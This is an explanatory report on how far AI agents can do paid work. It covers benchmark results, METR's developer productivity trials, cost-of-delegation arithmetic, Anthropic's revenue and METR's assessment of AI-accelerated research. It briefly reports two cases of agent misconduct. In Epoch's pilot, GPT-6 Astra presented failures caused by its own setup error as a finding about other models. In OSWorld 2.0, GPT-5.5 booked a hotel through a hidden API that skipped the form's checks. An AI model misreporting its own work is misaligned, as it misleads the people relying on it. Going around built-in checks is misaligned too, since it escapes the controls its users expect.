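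GDPval tasks come with the necessary files and complete instructions, which real requests often lack. About 5% of the tasks are also set at a time that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model that can search the web may look up what happened.

Epoch AI tested models on work that its staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the grading criteria on average. Epoch would still have rejected or revised the result of every task.

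Some of the mistakes could have misled a reader. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to follow, but produced a cluttered chart.

Epoch repeated the trial in November with six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Hong reports that none met Epoch's standard for employees. Agents can do some of Epoch's work, though. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops tasks once agents master them understates how much of the job agents can do.

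### Why the same model can score 71% and 2.5%

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance projects, although at different reasoning settings. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 30% on APEX-Agents, a test of work in banking, consulting and law, and about 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Most of each gap must come from differences between the tests, since the same model took both.

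| Test | Typical work | Average human time | What the score counts | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Designs, video, audio and 3D models | 29 hours | Projects that people judge as good as a professional's | 15.8%, Claude Fable 5, July 2026 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional projects in 55 fields | Days or weeks for the original projects | Results checked by a program | Under 50% on the easiest tier and under 10% on the hardest, GPT-5.5 in Codex, June 2026 |
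| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law | 2 hours | Results that an AI judge checks against set criteria | 30%, Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
| GDPval | Research, writing and office documents | 7 hours | Results that experts prefer or rate equal | 74%, GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026 |
| Epoch's trial | Epoch's own research and graphics | Not given | Share of grading criteria met | 65%, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, October 2026 |

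Part of the difference comes from what the agent has to produce. GDPval tasks mostly require text and office files, which models handle well. The freelance projects mostly require pictures, sound or 3D models, and an agent may need several unfamiliar programs to make them.

Human working time explains less of the difference in scores. GDPval tasks take people more than three times as long as APEX-Agents tasks, but models score higher on GDPval. APEX-Agents is designed to be hard for models and puts the relevant files among unrelated ones. An agent preparing the quote in GDPval is given the right price list, while one in APEX-Agents may first have to find the right client.

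Epoch's 65% includes credit for partly completed tasks, so an agent could reach it without completing any task. GDPval compares two pieces of work, so an AI result can win without being good enough to send to a customer.

Brand and Burnham note that GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index all give the agent a single set of instructions and grade the result. In real work, a client who ordered a ring might look at a sketch, object to the prongs and get a better version the next day. The work may also depend on company policies or earlier decisions that the instructions don't mention. So even a very high score would be stronger evidence that people can delegate separate tasks to an agent than that the agent can replace an employee.

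### When can an imperfect agent save time?

An employee who delegates a job still has to explain it, check the result and repair or redo failed work. Let b be the time spent on the briefing, c the time spent checking and r the time needed to put right an unacceptable result. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the employee spends an average of

b + c + (1 − p) × r

Suppose a freelancer would need 11.5 hours for a project and gives it to an agent with a 15.8% chance of success. If failed work is useless, the freelancer then has to do the whole project. In that case, delegating saves time on average only if briefing the agent and checking its work take less than 0.158 × 11.5, or about 1.8 hours. If failed work is good enough to halve the remaining job, the limit rises to about 6.7 hours.

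Whether an agent saves time can depend more on how easily someone can repair its failed results than on how often it succeeds. An agent that never completes an Epoch task might still save a researcher hours by producing a usable draft. But if the draft confidently states a conclusion based on a faulty experiment, finding the fault could take longer than starting again.

Upwork tested agents on 322 jobs that clients had posted and freelancers had completed. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* says that knowing what the agents finished is less useful than knowing what people must put in to get them to finish. Researchers have to compare people working with and without AI to measure whether it saves time overall.

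### METR's 2025 trial

Between February and June 2025, METR compared how long 16 experienced developers took to complete tasks with and without AI. The developers chose 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), according to METR (2026).

The developers had expected AI to make them faster, and Rob Bowley's blog post *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) notes that they thought it was doing so. It actually slowed them down. They may have noticed the code appearing quickly and paid less attention to the time they spent writing prompts, waiting and fixing the output. Their mistake is a good reason to doubt surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

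The slowdown finding applies to the tools of early 2025 and to developers who knew their code well. Claude Code was new then, and models that made coding agents more dependable, such as Claude Opus 4.5, came out months later, so the finding is poor evidence about the agents of December 2026. *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* similarly treats the slowdown as valid for its setting, but not as a measure of how AI tools affect experienced developers now.

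### Why the second trial broke down

METR began a second trial in August 2025. Ten developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and together they submitted more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval | A one-hour task would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 71 minutes |
| Returning developers, later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% | 49 minutes |
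| New developers, later trial | −4% | −15% to +9% | 58 minutes |

Both later estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals also include zero effect and a small slowdown. Bowley warns against treating the 18% as a new measure of the productivity gain. That figure covers only the ten returning developers, and METR considers the data from the whole trial unreliable.

The main problem with METR's study was that developers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks by hand. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One told METR that they avoided submitting tasks that AI could do in two hours but that would take them 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to say no.

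Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each by hand, and AI saves 5% on each. A tenth task takes 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. If the developer submits only the first nine, the trial records a 5% saving. All ten would take 38 hours by hand and about 19 with AI, a saving of about half. Because developers may leave out such tasks, METR thinks its estimates are likely to understate the effect for these developers.

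The developer in this example isn't necessarily twice as productive. Without AI, they might never have done the tenth task, because it wasn't worth 20 hours of their time. Some developers told METR they were choosing different kinds of work to suit their agents, so the hours saved may not match the value gained.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to estimate how much the tasks and developers missing from the trial affect its result. The trial found an overall speedup of about 6%, and adjusting for the missing tasks and developers raises it to about 20%. The author chose assumptions that favour a large speedup, so 20% shows how much their absence could plausibly change the result and isn't a best guess.

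Agents also make working time harder to define. A developer might spend 10 minutes describing a bug, work on something else for an hour while the agent fixes it, and then spend 15 minutes reviewing the patch. The task took 85 minutes from start to finish but only 25 minutes of the developer's attention. Some developers told METR it was hard to report their time when they worked this way, and METR considers the figures unreliable for people running several agents at once.

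METR is considering other study designs. If it assigned the tasks itself, developers couldn't hold back those best suited to AI, but the work would be less like what they normally do. It could also have each developer use AI for all tasks or for none. That would avoid bias from developers choosing which tasks to submit, but even fewer AI enthusiasts might agree to take part, and the results would be less precise.

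### What developers report and what companies count

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers in late 2025, interviewed 53 people and analysed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* relays that the employees reported a 50% productivity gain and that pull requests per engineer per day had increased.

The estimate from Anthropic's engineers is far above METR's measured effects. Both could be roughly right, since the engineers had easy access to the tools and could choose the work that suited them. But people in METR's first trial badly misjudged the effect of AI, and these engineers work for the company that sells Claude Code. The survey also had no comparison group.

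Pull requests are easier to count, but they measure activity. An engineer may split the same work into more pull requests, or open a second one to fix the first. METR reports that Claude Code writes about 4% of the commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, which is also a measure of activity. This is good evidence that people use the tool, but it doesn't show what they would have produced without it.

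More code also means more to review. Suppose an engineer spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, and an agent halves that. The engineer saves eight hours, or 20% of the week. If the engineer then spends four extra hours reviewing agents' code, the saving falls to 10%. If a colleague does the reviewing instead, the engineer still appears to save 20%, but the colleague spends the extra four hours.

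Some of the reviewed code will need more work, like the SWE-bench Verified patches that passed the tests but would have been rejected by maintainers. In METR's second trial, some developers said that the quality of their code, tests or documentation differed depending on whether they had used AI. Developers who finished a task sooner could therefore have worked faster or less thoroughly, and those who took longer might have written better tests.

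A task's recorded time doesn't include work on defects found after the task ends. For example, the comma fix in the expenses program might have saved its developer an hour, but the program still misread large German bills. If the finance department later spends five hours finding and correcting the affected claims, the company has lost four hours overall, but a study that timed only the original fix would record a saving of one hour.

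## Why are these agents considered economically important?

These agents are considered economically important for three reasons. Much paid work is done in software, and an agent that can use existing programs could do that work without new integration. Software is expensive to write, so cheaper code should change what gets built. AI research is largely software work, so coding agents should speed up the development of better AI. The best evidence so far is of demand. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, though that figure covers all of its products.

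### When does delegating a task pay?

The calculation for time saved works for money too. Suppose a task costs $96 when a person does it. An agent's attempt costs $10, and checking the result costs $15. If the agent succeeds with probability p and a person redoes every failure by hand, the expected cost is

10 + 15 + (1 − p) × 96

At a 50% success rate, the expected cost is $73, so delegating saves $23 on average. At 25%, the expected cost is $97, which is $1 more than doing the work without the agent. The break-even rate is 25 ÷ 96, or about 26%. At these prices, an agent can fail almost three times in four and still pay for itself, but the best published rate on the Remote Labor Index, 15.8%, would be too low.

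This assumes that the person checking catches every failure. Suppose one failure in five slips through and costs $500 to put right later. Each failure then costs an average of 0.8 × $96 + 0.2 × $500, or $176.80, instead of $96:

| Agent's success rate | Expected cost if checks catch every failure | Expected cost if one failure in five slips through |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $97 | $158 |
| 50% | $73 | $113 |
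| 75% | $49 | $69 |
| 90% | $35 | $43 |

The break-even success rate rises from 26% to 60%, so delegating at a 50% success rate now loses money. At that rate, delegating loses money whenever a missed error costs more than about $326.

The $96 figure leaves out the cost of human mistakes. If an employee makes the same $500 mistake in 5% of tasks, doing the task by hand costs $121 on average. Delegating it to an agent with a 50% success rate then costs about $123, nearly the same. A company can't tell whether an agent saves money without knowing how often its own staff get the task wrong, and few companies are likely to have measured that.

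Falling prices help less than one might expect. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the $10 attempt would cost 77 cents a year later, and the break-even rate with perfect checks would drop from 26% to 16%. It could hardly drop further, because checking would still cost $15. Customers also tend to move to stronger models instead of buying last year's performance for less. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports a smaller figure from Anthropic, a 40% cut in customers' cost per task between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

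### Can agents do without connectors?

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for computer use when the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September. He said companies had been held back by "people writing connectors", although every program already has an interface built for a very general intelligence, its human user. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had discussed training an agent on pixels, keyboard and mouse since the company's earliest days.

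The economic case for agents that use the screen is strongest for programs that few people use. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 5.5 cost $2.90 per office task when it worked through the browser and $0.94 when it used code. If a connector saved as much on each run and cost $20,000 to build and maintain, it would pay for itself after about 10,000 runs. A company that files 50,000 expense claims a year would therefore benefit from building one. A company that uses an old customs website twice a month would never recover the cost, so it has to choose between an agent that uses the screen and an employee.

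The leading agents don't always use the screen in the way Brockman describes. Steelman Labs looked at how GPT-5.5 booked a hotel suite in OSWorld 2.0. The agent read the website's source code, found the internal API and sent the reservation straight to it. Steelman Labs, which is developing a rival approach, counts this as a failure, since reverse-engineering a website is harder than clicking a button. For a customer it may be a success, because the agent wrote the connector without a developer. But the booking also skipped any checks built into the form.

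Low success rates still limit the agents' economic value. Scores are rising quickly, but GPT-6 Astra reached only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its tests of professional work. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 18.1% and Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 31.4%.

Besides arranging the technical connection, a company must decide which accounts the agent can use and who answers for what it does. Anthropic warned in its application to sell shares that it is unclear when an agent's actions could legally bind the organisation using it, and that human reviewers may not keep up (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). A connector written by a developer raises fewer of these questions because it can only do what the developer programmed.

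Spending figures suggest that the use of agents for office work is at an early stage. Rijo reports from the filing that users of Claude's enterprise plan who don't write code cost their employers an average of less than $75 a month. That is less than the price of one task in the example above. Low spending could mean that these employees get little from the product, or that they get a lot for little money. Anthropic also reports that Cowork's adoption outpaced Claude Code's at the same point after release, which favours the second explanation, though Cowork launched with a much larger existing customer base.

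### Does cheaper code change what gets built?

Willison argues that programmers have many of their habits because code has been expensive to write. A few hundred lines of tested code used to take most developers a day or more, so teams spent a lot of effort deciding what was worth writing. If the cost falls far enough, people will write programs that nobody would have paid for before.

Suppose a program for checking mileage claims would save a company $3,000 a year. If it costs $15,000 to build, it takes five years to pay for itself, and the company keeps using a spreadsheet. Agents that cut the cost to $3,000 would shorten that to one year, and the company would have the program built. The argument predicts changes like this, which would increase the number of small programs in use more than the speed of existing projects.

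But writing code is only part of the cost. If it accounts for 40% of the $15,000 and an agent makes it free, the program still costs $9,000, and the payback time falls from five years to three. The company still has to work out its mileage rules, test the program and keep it running. Agents would have to take over some of this work too before the price fell to $3,000.

The benefits may also grow less than the volume of code. A commenter on an essay by Kwa, one of the researchers behind METR's time horizons, described testing more product ideas in code for less money but finding good ones about as often as before. In a survey published in May (METR, 2026), participants reported a median threefold increase in speed with AI tools, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. Self-reports have proved unreliable in this field, but the gap between the two figures is plausible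 because people use cheap tools partly for work of little value.

### What customers are paying

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) takes these figures from the amended filing of 2 November. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and about 250 had spent over $10 million. Net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as they had a year earlier. The price of a given level of performance fell sharply during that year, and customers responded by buying far more AI, as the argument about cheap code would predict.

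These totals cover everything Anthropic sells. In February, Anthropic (2026) put the run rate of its coding agent, Claude Code, at over $2.5 billion (a run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year). Both the run rate and the number of weekly users had more than doubled since the start of the year.

OpenAI publishes less evidence of its agents' economic importance. Fortune (2026) puts OpenAI's revenue run rate at over $40 billion, compared with $47 billion for Anthropic in May, but cautions that the companies may calculate the figure differently. OpenAI announced in September that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, but this includes everyone who asks ChatGPT a question, many of whom may never have run an agent.

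Revenue shows what customers will pay, not how much they gain. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) thinks the price is more likely to understate the value, because cheap open models keep prices down. That seems right for customers who know what they are getting. But a company that is still experimenting pays as much for failed attempts as for successful ones, and it may take a year to find out whether the work was sound.

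Meeting the demand is expensive. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Its filing attributes the loss to a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations and $5.0 billion of computing bought at short notice, which costs much more than computing under long contracts. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. Its commitments, nearly all for computing, total about $895 billion, or 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace, so they make sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly.

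### Programmers' jobs and software companies' shares

If agents were already replacing programmers, employment of programmers should be falling. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records to show that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its late 2022 peak by July 2025, while employment of older developers had held steady or grown.

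Coding agents can't have caused most of that fall. Claude Code came out in February 2025 and didn't become dependable until the end of that year. Earlier AI tools may have contributed, but interest rates also rose in 2022 and technology companies stopped the rapid hiring of the pandemic years. The economists found a similar pattern across occupations exposed to AI when they compared workers within the same firms, so a general slump in technology is a less complete explanation. Their data end too early to measure the effect of agents.

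Even good data from 2026 would be hard to interpret. If agents halve the labour in each project and companies start twice as many projects, employment stays the same. Junior jobs could also decline because experienced programmers delegate small tasks to agents, even if the total amount of programming work does not fall for some time.

In early February 2026, shares in software and data companies fell sharply, losing about $285 billion in value according to Bloomberg, after Anthropic released plug-ins that adapted Cowork to fields such as law. Some investors evidently feared that customers would write their own programs, or would need fewer licences once an agent did the work of several employees.

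The fall in share prices reflects what investors expect. It is evidence that they took agents seriously, but not much evidence about whether agents will mainly replace existing software or use it. If agents can write replacements cheaply, existing programs will lose value. If agents mainly work by using existing programs, companies will still need those programs, although suppliers that charge per employee may have to change their pricing.

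### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

The argument that agents could speed up AI research has the largest implications, because faster research would improve agents at every other kind of work. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, as Anthropic's core business plan. OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark said that earlier models played a major role in supervising the training of GPT-6 Astra, a first for the company.

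METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gave outsiders their best view yet of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. The team concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

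The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

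METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was and weaken the main finding. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, which would not weaken the finding.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. If the pace has risen to 1.4 times the old rate, as the other estimate has it, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.3 times. METR also found that AI can't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers described "signs of life".

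Outsiders cannot check the central judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This finding would be significant, but Anthropic also redacted the details about bottlenecks.

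METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work. One member of its team discussed a role with Anthropic and declined a job offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety. Readers therefore depend on METR's judgement more than they would for an ordinary study, as METR acknowledges, though none of this suggests that the estimate is wrong.

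Anthropic's statements about how much AI was speeding up its research changed between August and November. In a public report in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the report was less certain, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet its definition of dramatically accelerated progress. On 10 November, it told them that it had met the definition, based on its expectations for future models and its overall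 rate of progress rather than on observations of current models.

### How much faster would the researchers have to be?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that a doubled pace implies a much larger effect on researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

Progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms, and the overall rate of progress is the sum of their growth rates. Suppose each used to contribute half. If compute keeps growing as before, the contribution from algorithms has to rise from 0.5 to 1.5 for the overall rate to double, so algorithms must improve three times as fast. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

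Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. In a simple model that treats the two as equally important, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Without more computing, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough figure for today is ten times the labour, as if each researcher got through about ten days' work in a day. Anthropic staff have informally reported a factor of about 12.

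The result depends heavily on its starting point. If we start from METR's estimate of 1.4 and assume that algorithms contributed half of earlier progress, algorithms would have to improve 1.8 times as fast, which under the model would require only about 3.2 times the labour. The result's agreement with the staff's reports is also weak support, because developers in trials have judged their own speed badly.

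Kwa reached a similar conclusion from a different figure. Anthropic had reported that contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and each piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only double their output of code. An eightfold rise would therefore mean that the other work isn't a strict bottleneck. Kwa estimates that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, but notes that others at METR disagree. The estimate also depends on the extra code being useful, and agents can easily write programs that are twice as long as a person would have made them, or that a person wouldn't have written at all.

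### Shorter and longer forecasts

OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Brockman ended the press briefing for Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era". The published evidence does not support his claim under that definition. When Epoch AI tested Astra on Epoch's own office work, none of the results was good enough to use without revision.

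Others think that such systems are close. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel previously thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel said he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

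In a debate that Patel hosted two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. That is a high probability for something so drastic, so Erdil's view is less dismissive than the 2040 date suggests.

Much of the disagreement is about how far progress on problems with checkable answers carries over to other work. A mathematical proof is either valid or not, and a model can practise on millions of problems with clear answers. METR's estimate likewise covers well-specified tasks. A model has less to practise on when it must decide which product to build or predict whether a client will accept a design. If AI researchers mostly need skills that can be practised on checkable problems, Patel could be right about AI research but too early about every other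 field.

METR's report surprised people, which is a reason to take short forecasts seriously. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the question closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear only when the data include models that Anthropic hasn't released.

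Sceptics of rapid economic change mostly argue that adoption will be slow. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations have to change how they work and must be cautious where mistakes are dangerous. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity across the American economy by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks that companies could profitably automate in that time, 4.6%, by an average cost saving of about 14%.

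Acemoglu gets 4.6% by assuming that AI can affect about a fifth of all tasks and that automating just under a quarter of those will be profitable. Both assumptions date from before agents could use a screen reliably. If automating half of the affected tasks were profitable instead, the gain would be about 1.4%. The method would give a much larger number only if agents took on many more kinds of task or cut costs much more on each one. It also leaves out goods and scientific results that nobody could produce before, which are mostly what people who expect major change soon have in mind.

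### Which observations would separate these views?

Revenue growth is the easiest to follow. Todd calculates that Anthropic has been growing about tenfold a year and asks whether it can keep this up as it becomes the larger part of the industry. Growing tenfold in a year requires 78% growth each quarter. Revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, a rate that would produce a little under fivefold growth in a year. Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates that the run rate rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October, which is slower still.

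One slow quarter can have many causes. Mowshowitz attributes this one to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals'. If so, customers may have bought agents from OpenAI instead. Anthropic was also paying extra for computing power at short notice, so it may have had trouble meeting demand. Growth across all the leading companies would be a better test than growth at Anthropic alone.

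| Observation | Expected if progress and adoption are fast | Expected if either is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace of improvement, measured on new and unsaturated tests | Keeps rising above twice the old rate | Settles or falls as good ideas get harder to find |
| Spending by office users who don't write code | Rises far above $75 a month | Stays low outside programming |
| Time spent checking agents' work | Falls as missed errors become rare | Uses up much of what the agents save |
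| Productivity outside technology companies | Rises within a few years | Changes little despite heavy AI use |

The figures in the first row would be the earliest to distinguish Cotra's view from Erdil's, but the companies hold them internally. METR saw them because Anthropic gave it access, and METR notes that it could lose access in future because it criticized redactions. Revenue will be easier to see, because a company listed in the United States has to publish its accounts every quarter. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares at an expected price of $70 to $78 each.
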